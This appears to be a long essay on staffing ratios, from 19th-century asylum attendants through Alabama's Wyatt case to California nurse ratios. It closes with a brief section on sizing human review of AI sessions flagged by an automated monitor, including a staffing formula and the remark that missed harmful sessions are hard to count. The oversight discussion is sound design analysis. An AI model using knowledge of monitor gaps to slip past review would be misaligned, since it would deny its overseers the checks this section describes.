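Clark dismissed several attendants for violence. One had abused several patients on the same ward. A night watchman had kicked a patient and beaten him with a stick, and an assistant physician had seen a woman attendant punch a patient. Clark was more lenient about rough handling. When a patient accused an attendant, Addie, and the only other witness said he had seen nothing wrong, Clark gave Addie a warning because "it was evident there was something" in the complaint.

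Moran thinks exhausting days explain much of the rough handling better than cruelty does. This is plausible, and patients also struck attendants. One attendant said a patient had kicked him in the groin so hard that he needed surgery. But everyone at Toronto worked long hours with too few colleagues, and only some hit patients, so hiring and supervision must have mattered too.

Isaac Ray, the superintendent of the Butler Hospital in Rhode Island, had given a different explanation in about 1852, based on attendants' wages and character. In *The Popular Feeling Towards Hospitals for the Insane*, he admitted to his fellow superintendents that attendants sometimes abused their trust. He wanted hospitals to say so openly and use it to argue for "a better and more expensive class of persons", paid for by charging patients more. He also criticized hospitals that put their most violent patients in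 a separate building, because the people who needed the closest supervision then got the least. Such a building could have been dangerous even with plenty of attendants, since the officers seldom went there.

The same essay helps explain why abuse could go on for so long. Ray believed that most complaints were false and that few traits were as common among patients as "a total disregard of veracity". A superintendent who thought this way would have ignored many true complaints. Clark was at least sometimes willing to believe a patient, as in the case of the watchman with the stick.

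The public believed Clifford Beers, which was unusual for a patient. He spent most of 1900 to 1903 in three Connecticut institutions and published an account of them, *A Mind That Found Itself*, in 1908. He described attendants who beat and choked patients, including him. One attendant told Beers that when he first came he would never have believed he could strike a patient, but that he now enjoyed it. At a private hospital, a physician kept Beers in a straitjacket at night for three weeks. Understaffing might have made all of this more likely, but Beers mainly describes what attendants learned from one another and what physicians allowed. Extra attendants might have reported the violence or joined in.

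Outside inspection made a difference in New York. When the Commission in Lunacy toured the county asylums in 1889, it found conditions so bad that its report helped persuade the legislature to move poor patients into state hospitals. The keeper of one county poorhouse had publicly boasted that he kept insane people for ninety cents a week each, including food, clothing, heating and medical care. That sum can't have paid for many attendants or much food. The commission later ordered hospitals to forward patients' letters to judges and certain other officials unopened, and it investigated hundreds of complaints.

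Outsiders could still miss a lot if they relied on the people in charge. In 1895 the New York legislators praised the commission for cutting $300,000 from the hospitals' running costs in one year, about a sixth of what MacDonald said the state hospitals had spent the year before. The legislators reported that care had not suffered at all. They may have been right, since much of the saving came from checking prices and buying supplies more carefully. But their evidence on the commission came from its own members and employees, who had made the cuts.

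During the Second World War, many attendants left for the armed forces or for better-paid work, and the government assigned some conscientious objectors to mental hospitals. These men worked without wages, and most had no hospital career to protect. At Byberry, Philadelphia's huge state hospital, some kept records of what they saw, and one, Charles Lord, secretly took photographs. In May 1946, *Life* magazine published his pictures of naked men in bare, crowded rooms.

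The objectors had done the job themselves, so they are better witnesses on staffing than a one-time visitor. But they arrived when hospitals were unusually short of staff, so what they saw may have been worse than in peacetime. Albert Deutsch, a journalist who wrote about state hospitals in the same decade, called overcrowding and understaffing "twin diseases" and blamed both on a lack of state money. Byberry had both, and hiring more attendants would have left each one with fewer patients but would not have made more room for them.

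## Why did the staffing standards give way?

The Association of Medical Superintendents of American Institutions for the Insane never voted to lower its minimum of one attendant for every ten patients. It reprinted the standard unchanged in 1876, when the Toronto asylum had about one for every sixteen. But since 1853 hospitals had filled with people who did not recover, and states found it easier to enlarge an old building than to pay for a new one. Officials had also begun to judge hospitals by their cost per patient. The association could object, but it had no power to enforce its standards, and in 1866 its own members voted to allow hospitals more than twice as large as Kirkbride wanted.

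### Patients who did not leave

A hospital of fixed size can take new patients only as fast as others leave. Suppose one with 250 beds admits 100 people a year, and 60 of them recover, go home or die within the year. If the other 40 stay for good, long-stay patients will occupy every bed in a little over six years. The hospital must then turn people away, discharge some patients, or expand.

Real hospitals were already filling with incurable patients by the 1860s. Pliny Earle, the superintendent at Northampton, Massachusetts, said in 1866 that about twenty of his 350 patients were curable. Northampton was an extreme case, because perhaps half of its patients had already been in another hospital. Lockhart, the superintendent of Indiana's hospital, considered more than 1,000 people in the state incurable, and the hospital had room for about 300 patients of any kind. His predecessor had asked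 for more room every year for ten years. Kirkbride wrote in the 1880 edition of his book (hosted at Kirkbride Buildings) that chronic cases commonly made up at least half of the patients in a full state hospital.

Most state hospitals, Isaac Ray wrote, discharged people who seemed incurable to make room for those who had recently fallen ill (quoted in *Provision for the Insane in the United States*, Illinois State Commissioners of Public Charities, 1885). Many of the people they discharged eventually arrived at a poorhouse or a jail. Ray thought this had reversed the purpose of the whole movement. The first campaigners for state hospitals had wanted to get people out of jails and poorhouses, but by 1866 the question was how to get them out of the hospital. In New York the law required the state asylum at Utica to discharge poorer patients who seemed incurable whenever it needed the beds.

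### The Willard Asylum

In 1864 New York's legislature authorized Sylvester Willard, secretary of the state medical society, to investigate how people with mental illness lived in the county poorhouses. Local physicians visited the poorhouses and filled in his questionnaire. They counted 1,345 of these people in 55 counties. Some poorhouses kept people chained to the floors and walls of windowless basements, outhouses and sheds, according to VCU Libraries' *New York States County Poor Houses 1864*.

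The legislature responded in April 1865 by creating a state asylum for chronic patients. The act, which appears in Inmates of Willard's *1864 The Willard Asylum and Provisions For The Insane*, provided $75,000 and required most counties to send poor people to Utica if they had been ill for less than a year. Those ill for longer would move from the poorhouses to the new asylum, and Utica could no longer send its chronic patients back to the counties. Willard died of typhoid fever before the act passed, and the legislators named the asylum after him. The asylum became the largest psychiatric institution in New York, according to Emerging Civil War's *A Colony for Incurables* (2026).

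Most superintendents hated the idea. George Cook, who owned a private asylum in western New York, defended it in April 1866 at the Washington meeting of the Association of Medical Superintendents of American Institutions for the Insane. The association published a stenographer's record of the debate as *On Hospitals for the Insane*.

Cook agreed that ordinary hospitals were better. But he said that New York had tried and failed for fifteen years to get more of them, and that Ohio and Massachusetts, with three each, still left most of their chronic patients in almshouses. By insisting on a standard that no state would fully fund, the association was in effect helping to keep these patients there.

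Building costs lend his argument some support. According to the Illinois State Commissioners of Public Charities, hospitals on Kirkbride's pattern cost $1,000 to $1,200 a bed. Massachusetts legislators had hesitated to spend $250,000 on a new asylum, which at that price would have housed roughly 210 to 250 people. In *The Chronic Insane* (1878), Walter Kempster put the cost of Willard's plain outlying buildings at $500 to $600 a patient. Kempster ran a state hospital in Wisconsin and opposed separate asylums, so he had no reason to understate that cost. At that price, $250,000 would have housed 420 to 500 people, although the buildings would still have needed a kitchen, a laundry and a boiler house. Willard as a whole was more expensive per patient, because its main building cost about $1,400 a patient.

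Cook's opponents feared that a cheap asylum would replace a good one. Lockhart thought the people of Indiana would be satisfied once they had second-rate asylums and would stop paying for anything better. Peck of Ohio believed his legislature would have given nothing to its ordinary hospitals if New York had already started to build Willard. This didn't happen in New York itself, which founded two more state hospitals in 1866 and 1869. But according to Canton Asylum for Insane Indians' *The Chronic Insane*, most patients in asylums for the chronic insane stayed there for life, so the opponents were right about that.

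In 1885, the Illinois commissioners concluded that Willard's supporters had been right, because the hospitals their opponents promised had never emptied the poorhouses. The commissioners were hardly neutral, since their own board had taken part in the campaign for simpler, detached buildings. But their argument is strong, because a staffing ratio covers only the people inside the hospital, and a hospital can protect its ratio by leaving everyone else in the poorhouses.

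### Did chronic patients need fewer attendants?

Some supporters of cheaper buildings also expected to need fewer attendants. Walker, who ran Boston's asylum, wanted to keep most chronic patients in ordinary hospitals but house those with advanced dementia separately. (Physicians then used "dementia" for a severe loss of mental powers at any age.) He thought more of these patients could live on one ward, which would save attendants. Earle thought a building full of them would need more attendants than the same patients had in the hospital. Walker had said earlier in the debate that these patients needed "the utmost care and constant attention", which fits Earle's view better than his own. Neither man gave any figures.

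The best evidence for economy came from Chipley of Kentucky, who strongly opposed separate asylums. He described a ward of about forty men with two attendants, where nearly all the men left after breakfast to work in the kitchen, laundry, boiler house, farm or garden and came back at noon for dinner. Chipley wanted to show that a separate asylum could not do this more cheaply. Cook replied that New York would not have urgently needed Willard if every state asylum had worked this way.

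One attendant for about twenty patients was half the association's minimum. Other employees supervised some of the working parties, so the hospital as a whole may have had a better ratio than this ward. But a superintendent described the ward to the men responsible for the minimum, and the published debate contains no objection to it.

Earle and Chipley could both have been right, because "chronic" described how long someone had been ill, not how much help they needed. One chronic patient might milk cows all morning, while another could not find his way to the dinner table. An asylum that took the first kind could manage with fewer attendants than one that took the second.

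### From 250 patients to 600

Cook asked the association to accept separate asylums for patients thought incurable where a state would otherwise leave them in poorhouses. He was the only member who voted for it. The others resolved that these patients should not be housed in separate institutions from curable ones. Nichols, the head of the government's hospital in Washington, then proposed letting a hospital grow to 600 patients if everyone in its district could reach it easily and it took the usual mix of cases. This passed by eight votes to six.

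Kirkbride, who was in the chair, voted against it. He argued that because the members had adopted the limit of 250 unanimously, they should not change it unless two-thirds of all superintendents were present. Several had already gone home, but a fuller meeting would probably not have saved the limit, because two of those who had left had asked a colleague to vote for Nichols's proposals. The association's 1876 pamphlet notes that the proposition Kirkbride opposed was the only 1866 proposition that members did not adopt unanimously.

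The two decisions were closely connected because the members had insisted that chronic patients belonged in ordinary hospitals, and states were not building enough of those, so the existing ones had to grow. Setting the number at six hundred also brought the rule into line with Utica, one of the members' leading hospitals, which already had that many patients. Its superintendent, John Gray, voted in favor.

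Chipley pointed out that Kirkbride himself had about 500 patients. Kirkbride answered that they lived in two separately run hospitals, one for each sex, and that each would get its own superintendent when he resigned. In 1880 he recommended the same arrangement to states that needed more room. In the chapter on the association at Kirkbride Buildings, he called the vote of 1866 "a bare majority" and kept 250 as the maximum for one building. He admitted that legislatures often paid for additions more readily than for new hospitals, and that an addition was better than nothing. But he denied that size saved much money. In his experience large hospitals wasted more and were harder to supervise, and their patients were less comfortable unless the officers took great care.

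### How the ratio could fall while the rule stayed

At the same meeting, the members declared that their earlier propositions on construction and organization were still in force. A hospital with 600 patients therefore needed at least 60 attendants. But the propositions on construction required at least sixteen wards and set no limit on the number of patients in each.

Kirkbride's hospital of 250 had about sixteen patients to a ward. By 1885, according to the Illinois State Commissioners of Public Charities, wards in hospitals of his type averaged about twenty-five. The commissioners did not say how many attendants worked on them. If each ward still had Kirkbride's two attendants, the ratio would have fallen as follows:

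| Hospital | Patients per ward | Attendants, at two per ward | Patients per attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 patients, 16 wards | 15.6 | 32 | 7.8 |
| 600 patients, 24 wards | 25 | 48 | 12.5 |
| 600 patients, 16 wards | 37.5 | 32 | 18.8 |

This is an inference from ward sizes, not from staffing records. Some hospitals surely hired a third attendant for a large ward, but Chipley's ward of forty men did not have one.

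The hospital in the middle row is twelve attendants short of the association's minimum. Yet its superintendent could find two attendants on every ward and conclude that he was keeping Kirkbride's rule. The hospital could have fallen short just by adding a few beds at a time to its wards, without anyone dismissing an attendant or deciding to lower the standard. Adding a third attendant to a ward would have meant paying another wage and finding the attendant somewhere to sleep.

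The association tried to stop the crowding. In 1872 its members called the admission of more patients than a building could hold "an evil of great magnitude" and said it was becoming common in nearly every part of the country. They sent their resolutions to the hospitals' boards and urged them to refuse patients beyond the number the superintendent thought he could treat well. They admitted that the patients turned away would suffer, but believed that refusing them would do the most good in the end.

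Boards faced no penalty for ignoring the letter, and obeying it meant leaving people in poorhouses and jails, which some superintendents could not bring themselves to do. Gray told the 1866 meeting that he had let a hundred extra patients crowd into Utica because he would not send helpless people away. His decision was understandable, but it gave his attendants a hundred more people to look after.

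### What a week's care cost

In 1866 the superintendents complained little about their running costs. Jones, one of the six who voted against the larger limit, said that legislatures cheerfully granted what hospitals asked for. Walker agreed about running costs but said that the trouble came when superintendents asked for a new building. Chipley worried that if saving money became the purpose of an institution, the man in charge would know that his credit would rise "just in proportion as he diminishes the expenses".

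Within a decade officials were comparing hospitals by weekly cost per patient. In 1874 New York's State Board of Charities recommended that the state care for chronic patients in institutions large enough to reduce maintenance to "the minimum per capita rate". Wisconsin's board then held up Willard as an example, saying it had kept more than a thousand chronic patients in 1876 for $2.83 a week each.

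Kempster looked up the figure in Willard's report and found that it left out clothing and the salaries of the senior officers, which brought the cost to $3.20. Kempster's hospital, which took both acute and chronic patients, had spent $3.13 counting the same expenses. He was furious when he wrote this and had a budget to defend, but the board does seem to have quoted only half a sentence from the report.

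By a rough calculation, a hospital that went from one attendant for every ten patients to one for every sixteen would have saved about $6 per patient a year in wages, or 12 cents a week. Attendants in Toronto earned about $13.50 a month in 1876, if we take the middle of the men's and women's pay ranges and assume equal numbers of each. At that rate, wages came to about $16 per patient a year with the first ratio, or a tenth of what Willard spent, and about $10 with the second. The hospital would have saved somewhat more because it had fewer attendants to feed.

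Twelve cents was less than 4% of Willard's weekly cost, so attendants' wages were far from the only place to save money. Walker pointed out how much a hospital could save by spending one cent less on each meal. At three meals a day, this comes to almost $11 per patient a year, nearly twice the saving on attendants' wages. But according to Gray, the asylum at Worcester, Massachusetts, had tried a cheaper diet and given it up because hungry patients were harder to manage.

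Small savings mattered more when officials ranked hospitals against each other. Costs at Willard and Kempster's hospital differed by only seven cents a week, and a hospital that went from one attendant for every ten patients to one for every sixteen would have saved more than that. The board's members read the accounts, which would have shown the saving but not the rushed baths or unattended corridors. Kempster wrote that in twelve years he had never heard patients or their families complain that a hospital spent too much. They complained about food, cold and too few attendants.

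### Better-paid work and fading hopes of cure

Hospitals, including Toronto's, also lost attendants to employers who paid more. This cannot explain much of the change after 1854, because Kirkbride was already complaining about low pay that year. Departures reduce the ratio only while a post is empty. They do more harm by leaving hospitals with less experienced attendants, which the ratio does not measure. But they would have made it harder for a growing hospital to keep to the minimum, because it had to fill new posts as well as old ones.

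Hope of a cure had been one of the best arguments for spending money on patients, because a patient who recovered in a few months went home and cost the state nothing more, while one who did not could cost it money for decades. The Illinois commissioners thought the hospitals' founders might have exaggerated the chances of a cure. As chronic patients accumulated, any visitor could see that many patients were not getting better.

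Bancroft, the superintendent in New Hampshire, described how local officials then constantly asked him whether a patient was curable, because if the prospects were poor they wanted "to keep him cheaper". When he answered cautiously, they pressed him to let the patient go, sometimes before he could give treatment a fair trial. A poor prognosis could therefore make a patient less likely to recover.

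The superintendents replied that nobody could tell who would recover. Gray told them about a boy at Utica who had sat silent for months with his head down. Attendants had to lead him to meals. Gray had put a hand on the boy's head and pointed him out to a judge as a marked case of dementia. The boy later recovered and repeated what Gray had said. He had not gone to meals alone because he thought the food wasn't his, and he had been waiting to go home.

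Stories like this were a good reason to treat every patient with care, but a legislature could not tell from them how often such recoveries happened. Gray's better argument was that he wanted these patients to have the same comforts he would want in their place, and this argument did not depend on a cure.

### Which causes mattered most

Historians have disagreed about whether the asylum was bound to decline. David Rothman's *The Discovery of the Asylum* (1971) presents it as an attempt to restore social order, which its founders thought was breaking down, and traces later custodial care partly to that concern with order. Gerald Grob's *Mental Institutions in America* (1973) gives the founders more credit for humane motives and places more emphasis on unintended consequences, as hospitals grew and filled with chronic patients. Nancy Tomes's *A Generous Confidence* (1984) focuses on Kirkbride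 and the families and other patrons whose trust he had to win.

The debate of 1866 fits Grob's account best. Nearly everyone in the room wanted better care for chronic patients, and the members approved larger hospitals mainly because the alternatives seemed worse. They also had their own interests. Brown, who ran the Bloomingdale Asylum in New York, admitted that his institution and Cook's would probably both do better if no state hospital opened nearby.

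Tomes's emphasis on patrons helps explain why Kirkbride could hold out for a limit of 250 patients when others could not. Private donors had paid for his second hospital when the first was full. A superintendent who depended on the legislature had to accept whatever it would fund, which was often an extra wing.

The buildup of chronic patients best explains why hospitals grew. It came before the vote of 1866 and before most of the evidence that officials compared weekly costs. But it does not explain why the number of attendants failed to keep up with the number of patients, since a large hospital can employ as many attendants per patient as a small one. New York's public hospitals probably still met the minimum in 1894, after the state had taken in many chronic patients from the poorhouses, while Toronto, with about 650 patients, fell far short of it.

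New York was paying for attendants by then and Toronto was not, so money probably affected the ratio more than a hospital's size or the kind of patients it held. Doubts that patients could be cured made it easier to refuse the money, and better-paid jobs elsewhere made attendants more expensive to keep. The association's lack of power did not cause the shortage, but it allowed the shortage to last for decades, because a hospital that fell below one in ten kept its funding and its right to admit patients.

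## Did ratios last longer when the law required them?

Some legally required ratios did last longer. California has enforced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in general hospitals since 2004, and the evidence suggests that most nurses there work within them. In 1972 a federal judge ordered Alabama to staff its mental hospitals at fixed levels. The state took about 25 years to satisfy the court on staffing, and by then most of the patients were gone. The US government issued a minimum for nursing homes in 2024, but it failed before any home had to meet the required hours. Courts and state agencies could punish hospitals, which the superintendents' association could not do, but punishment did not provide the money or nurses needed to meet the ratios.

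### Alabama's 207 employees for every 250 patients

Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa opened in 1861 on Kirkbride's plan, with room for 250 patients. By 1970 it held about 5,000. That year a cut in the cigarette tax forced the state to dismiss 99 Bryce employees, according to Judge Wisdom's 1974 appeals court opinion in *Wyatt v. Aderholt*. Some of them sued, along with patients including a teenager named Ricky Wyatt. The lead defendant was Stonewall Stickney, the state's mental health commissioner. *Keys to the Asylum* (Waters, 1989) reports that Stickney later said he had planned to cause so much trouble that the legislature could not ignore his department. The case soon shifted from the employees' jobs to the patients' care. In 1971 the federal judge Frank Johnson ruled that people a state confines for treatment have a constitutional right to receive it.

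Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wyatt v. Stickney* reports that Bryce had about 900 psychiatric aides, the modern equivalent of attendants. That was one for every 5.6 patients, far better than the association's minimum. Yet the state's own consultants found that a single aide sometimes covered two or three wards with as many as 200 patients.

Shorter hours explain much of this. If we assume Toronto's 90-hour week for attendants in the 1850s, and 40 hours for Bryce's aides, we can compare the time that each patient's share of the staff came to:

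| | Patients per attendant or aide employed | Attendant or aide hours per patient per day |
|---|---|---|
| Association's minimum, 1853 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Kirkbride's two to a ward, 1854 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Bryce before the lawsuit, 1970 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Johnson's order, 1972 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The figures don't account for leave or sickness, so the actual hours were lower in every row. But they show how Bryce could employ more aides per patient than the 1853 minimum and still give each patient less of an aide's time.

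In April 1972 Johnson (1972), in *Wyatt v. Stickney*, listed the staff that Bryce and its sister hospital, Searcy, had to employ for every 250 patients. Kirkbride had also used a figure of 250 patients, although Johnson did not mention him. Johnson's list covers 35 kinds of job and totals 207.5 posts, including a half-time chaplain, against Kirkbride's 71. It required 92 aides where Kirkbride's ward rule needed 32 attendants, so both totals had nearly tripled. Because the aides worked a shorter week, they would have supplied only about 28% more hours than the attendants. Johnson also required six physicians, two of them psychiatrists, 18 nurses, four psychologists and seven social workers.

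Some of these numbers came from the state. Lawyers for both sides had met in Atlanta in January 1972 and agreed on many of the standards. The state's chief witness thought one psychiatrist, one psychologist and one social worker for every 125 patients would be enough, while the outside organizations advising the court wanted one of each for every 30 to 50. Johnson adopted the state's figure. Like the association's minimum, it rested on professional opinion, but this time the opinion came from a witness for the state, which would have to pay for the staff.

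### How Alabama came to meet the order

Johnson wrote that a lack of money could not excuse the state, but he was more cautious about forcing it to pay. He put off deciding whether to appoint an official to supervise the hospitals and whether to make the mental health board sell land. He also refused to stop new admissions, because he feared this would only deprive people of care they needed.

Governor George Wallace appealed, arguing that the standards would cost 60% of the state's annual budget outside education, plus $75 million for buildings. The patients' lawyers disputed this. Paul Davis, a reporter who covered the case, estimated that the staff would cost $1 million a year for every 250 patients. That is $20 million a year for Bryce's 5,000 patients, when the state was spending $26 million on all its mental health facilities. The appeals court upheld the right to treatment in 1974,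 but did not decide whether the Constitution required these particular numbers or whether a judge could rearrange a state's budget to pay for them.

The state did not comply. It could not recruit enough professionals, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama, and in *The Wyatt Standards* Bryce's fifth superintendent since the order named the staffing ratios among his major problems. In 1980 the court placed the whole department in receivership and chose the governor to run it, answerable to the court. He promised to meet nearly all the standards within 18 months but did not. The patients' lawyers then asked for an order making $146 million available for a single year (Thompson 1981, *Wyatt v. Ireland*). Myron Thompson, the judge who had taken over the case, never ordered the state to pay. A settlement in 1986 kept the standards but ended the receivership and the court's daily monitoring.

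Meanwhile the patients left. Bryce had more than 6,000 at its peak in 1969 and about 1,037 by the mid-1990s. Waters obtained the state's own totals:

| | 1971 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| Staff | 2,100 | 6,000 |
| Spending | $26 million | $226 million |

Johnson's rate required about 6,700 employees for 8,100 patients and about 1,660 for 2,000. With only 2,000 patients left, the staff of 1971 would have met the overall total without any hiring, although it would still have lacked psychiatrists and nurses. Alabama also nearly tripled its staff, and its spending roughly tripled after inflation, but the fall in patients did more to improve the ratio than the hiring did.

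It is hard to say how many patients left because of the order. American psychiatric hospitals and units were emptying anyway, and NRI's *Trends in Psychiatric Inpatient Capacity* reports that the number of residents fell 64% between 1970 and 2014. At Searcy, the number of patients had dropped by about 21% in eleven months before the lawsuit began, according to *The Treatment Program at Searcy Hospital Before and After Wyatt*. The order gave the state another reason to discharge patients quickly, since each discharge reduced the number of employees it had to find.

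Many of those discharged should never have been in Bryce, which had in effect been the state's nursing home. But Johnson's order did much less for patients after their release. It required the state to arrange their care, but not to build a statewide system that could provide it. In 1989 Alabama was only starting to create one, and Bryce's director expected half of the patients he released to come back.

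When the state asked to be freed from the case, the judge reviewed each standard separately. Thompson (1997), in *Wyatt by and Through Rawlins v. Rogers*, had no evidence that Bryce and Searcy were violating the staffing ratios, so he found that they complied. He also found widespread abuse, both by staff and between patients. One patient had suffered more than 40 injuries in under four years. On one long-term unit at Bryce, an average of more than seven years had passed since patients' last psychiatric assessment. Plenty of people worked at these hospitals by then, but the managers rarely investigated abuse properly or acted on what they found.

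The Wyatt case ended on December 5, 2003, 33 years after it began, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Bazelon Center's *Landmark Mental Disability Lawsuit Ends After 33 Years* (2003) reported that the governor promised the judge the state would keep to the standards "not only financially but in every way".

### California's ratios

A Minnesota case from the same period shows why it matters which ratio a law uses. A court had ordered the state institution for people with intellectual disabilities at Cambridge to employ one staff member for every two residents. *Welsch v. Likins Order 1976* (1976) records that the institution had met this overall ratio with about 321 full-time posts. It still often had too few people on duty, by day and by night, to keep residents safe.

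California's rule avoids this problem because it counts only the nurses present. The legislature passed the law in 1999 and left the health department to set the ratios. They took effect in January 2004, after three years of rulemaking and much litigation, according to a letter from the California Nurses Association (2025), a union. UNAC/UHCP's *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios* lists limits of five patients per nurse on a medical or surgical ward, four in an emergency department and one in an operating room. The limit for step-down units, which take patients who have just left intensive care, fell from four to three in 2008. The state's letter to hospitals about that change, California Department of Public Health's *AFL 07 26*, repeats that the ratio applies "at all times". The department takes this to include meal breaks, so a hospital must pay somebody to cover them.

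Hospitals have some choice in whom they count. Licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, can make up half of the total on most units, according to California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022). The ratio is a minimum, and hospitals must also score how ill their patients are and add nurses when the scores require it. In an unpredictable emergency, a hospital that falls short of the ratio can defend itself by showing that it acted promptly to find staff.

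In November 2004 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration issued emergency amendments to relax the ratios and to delay the limit of five patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards. The nurses' union sued, and a court in Sacramento blocked the changes, which lapsed a year later, according to the notes to *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 70217*. California's ratios were harder to loosen than the superintendents' limit on hospital size, which they could change by a vote among themselves, because the governor had to contend with a statute, a court and a union that could sue.

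Inspectors enforce the ratios, but for years a violation usually brought only an order to correct it. Since 2020 the state has been able to fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. Nurses probably do as much to enforce the rule as the inspectors, because every nurse on a surgical ward knows that the limit is five patients per nurse and would notice a sixth.

Most California hospitals seem to have complied with the state's nurse staffing mandate. Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed 22,336 hospital nurses in 2006 for *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010). In California, 88% of nurses on medical and surgical wards reported five patients or fewer on their last shift, compared with 33% in Pennsylvania and 19% in New Jersey.

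### Did patients do better?

Aiken and colleagues also compared surgical patients' deaths with nurses' workloads, and estimated that California's staffing levels would have prevented about 11% of surgical deaths in Pennsylvania and 14% in New Jersey. But they looked at a single point in time, and hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons, newer equipment or healthier patients. The study adjusted for many such differences but could not rule them all out.

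Studies that followed hospitals through the change found less benefit to patients. In *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (2013), Barbara Mark and colleagues compared California with other states before and after 2004. Staffing rose, and in some hospitals fewer patients died of treatable complications. But in some the recorded rate of infections from medical care went up, perhaps because extra nurses noticed more of them. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) looked at the hospitals that had to add the most nurses to comply, and found no clear improvement in pressure sores or deaths after complications.

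The best evidence in favor comes from Queensland, Australia. In July 2016 the state required 27 public hospitals to have one nurse for every four patients by day and every seven at night, averaged across a ward. In a 2021 paper in *The Lancet*, Matthew McHugh and colleagues compared these hospitals with 28 others, using records of about 489,000 patients from before the law and two years after. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios but did not fall in the others. Having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. The hospitals needed 167 more nurses, which cost about A$33 million, and the researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about twice that.

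Queensland did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the improvement. The staffing figures also came from surveys that not every nurse answered. Still, a before-and-after comparison with a control group is much stronger evidence than the superintendents had for the ratio of one in ten.

All of these studies concern general hospitals. Psychiatric staff spend more of their effort talking with and watching patients, and less on spotting physical problems such as heart failure, so the size of the effect may be different there.

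### The nursing-home rule that never took effect

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that pays for much of American nursing-home care, issued its final rule on minimum staffing. The rule would have required each home to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, with at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and at least 2.45 from nurse aides. It would also have required a registered nurse to be in the building at all times.

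The aides' share is one aide on duty for every 9.8 residents, averaged over day and night. The number is close to the association's minimum, but it requires far more staff because it counts only aides on duty. A home with 100 residents would need about 43 aides working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave, compared with ten attendants under the association's minimum.

California has a similar minimum. The California Department of Public Health's *Nursing Service* sets it at 3.5 hours, including 2.4 from nursing assistants. The federal agency estimated that 79% of homes nationwide would have to hire, and that the rule would cost about $43 billion over ten years. It did not promise to raise its payments to homes to match. The American Health Care Association, the main trade group, said that homes would need roughly 100,000 more workers, could not find them, and would have to turn residents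 away. The agency gave rural homes up to five years to comply and offered exemptions where workers were scarce.

Opponents used the delay to attack the rule in court and in Congress:

- **April 2025:** A federal judge in Texas struck down the staffing minimums. Congress had required a registered nurse for eight hours a day and otherwise "sufficient" staff, and the judge held that the agency could not replace this with numbers of its own.
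- **June 2025:** A federal judge in Iowa reached the same result.
- **July 2025:** Congress barred the agency from enforcing the minimums until the end of September 2034.
- **December 2025:** The agency repealed them, with effect from February 2026.

Homes must still have sufficient staff under the older law, but "sufficient" is much harder for an inspector to count than 3.48 hours.

### Why some ratios held

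Enforcement mattered but was not enough. Johnson's court had more power over Bryce than California's inspectors have over any hospital, yet Alabama still missed the standards for years. Lawyers there had to prove each failure, and the state could then promise to improve, whereas California's rule is simple enough for one nurse to notice a violation during a shift.

Money probably made more difference than the law. Queensland's government ran the hospitals and paid for the extra nurses. California's hospitals could pass some of the cost on to insurers, while nursing homes depend heavily on public programs whose rates they cannot set. Alabama's legislature had to find the money itself and delayed doing so for as long as it could.

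The supply of workers affected how quickly employers could meet a ratio. Queensland needed only 167 nurses, and California gave its hospitals more than four years' notice. Nursing homes needed tens of thousands of people for hard, badly paid work.

Some institutions can also meet a required ratio by reducing the number of patients instead of hiring staff. Alabama could send patients home and keep the savings. A California hospital that closes a bed loses the income from it, so hiring a nurse is often the better choice. Payments to nursing homes may not cover the extra wages, so leaving a bed empty could easily have been cheaper than filling it.

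### The case against a fixed number

A ratio assumes that every patient on a unit requires the same amount of work. Kirkbride had allowed for the differences by varying the size of his wards. The error can grow when a hospital shrinks, because the healthiest patients usually leave first. *Hospital Downsizing and Increased Frequency of Assaults on Staff* links one hospital's rising rate of assault injuries to this process and warns that a hospital with fewer patients may not need fewer staff. The evidence, which the article acknowledges is circumstantial, suggests that Alabama's better ratio after 1972 overstates the improvement in care.

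Hospitals often prefer to set staffing by scoring how ill each patient is, which is more accurate in principle. The California Nurses Association (2025) objects that scoring systems cannot determine staffing on their own and that a registered nurse's assessment should decide. A hospital that both pays the nurses and runs the scoring also has a conflict of interest. California's combination of a fixed minimum and extra nurses for sicker patients seems better than either method alone.

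The more serious objection is that a hospital without enough nurses may close beds, leaving the people who would have filled them with no care. California is now running this risk in psychiatry. Its 2004 ratios covered psychiatric units in general hospitals but not privately run psychiatric hospitals, although the union says the 1999 law called for ratios there too. In June 2026 the state imposed emergency rules on these private hospitals after citing them over at least 17 patient deaths, according to Working Nurse's *New Staffing Ratios for Psychiatric Hospitals*. They must have one licensed nurse for every six adults or five children, and they can no longer average their staffing across shifts.

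The hospitals' association predicts that members will close beds to avoid fines. It has an interest in saying so, but the requirement could have that effect. A hospital with 60 adult patients needs ten licensed nurses on every shift. If it can find only nine, it may have to limit itself to 54 patients, and its ratio will not count the people it turns away.

The rules also leave out unlicensed mental health technicians, who do much of the daily work on these wards and whose job is closest to that of Kirkbride's attendants. A hospital that dismissed technicians to pay for new nurses could meet the ratio with fewer people on the ward than before.

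## How many human reviewers does an AI system need?

The number of reviewers a company needs depends mostly on how many sessions its automated monitor passes to people and how long each one takes to check. In an invented example with 100,000 sessions a day, the company needs 40 reviewers at work and 60 on the payroll. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has reported figures that work out to about seven conversations a day for people to review, probably from a larger number of sessions than in the example. A good monitor can therefore replace most of the reviewers, but it is hard to tell how many harmful sessions it misses.

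### From sessions to payroll

AI sessions vary too much for a limit like California's five surgical patients per nurse, since one session may last seconds and another more than a day. The calculation has to start from the hours of review instead:

reviewers on duty = sessions a day × (flag rate + sampling rate) × hours per review ÷ productive hours per reviewer per day

people on the payroll = reviewers on duty × relief factor

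The sampling rate is the share of sessions that reviewers pick at random, whether or not the monitor found anything wrong. Productive hours are the hours a reviewer spends reviewing each day, excluding breaks, meetings and training.

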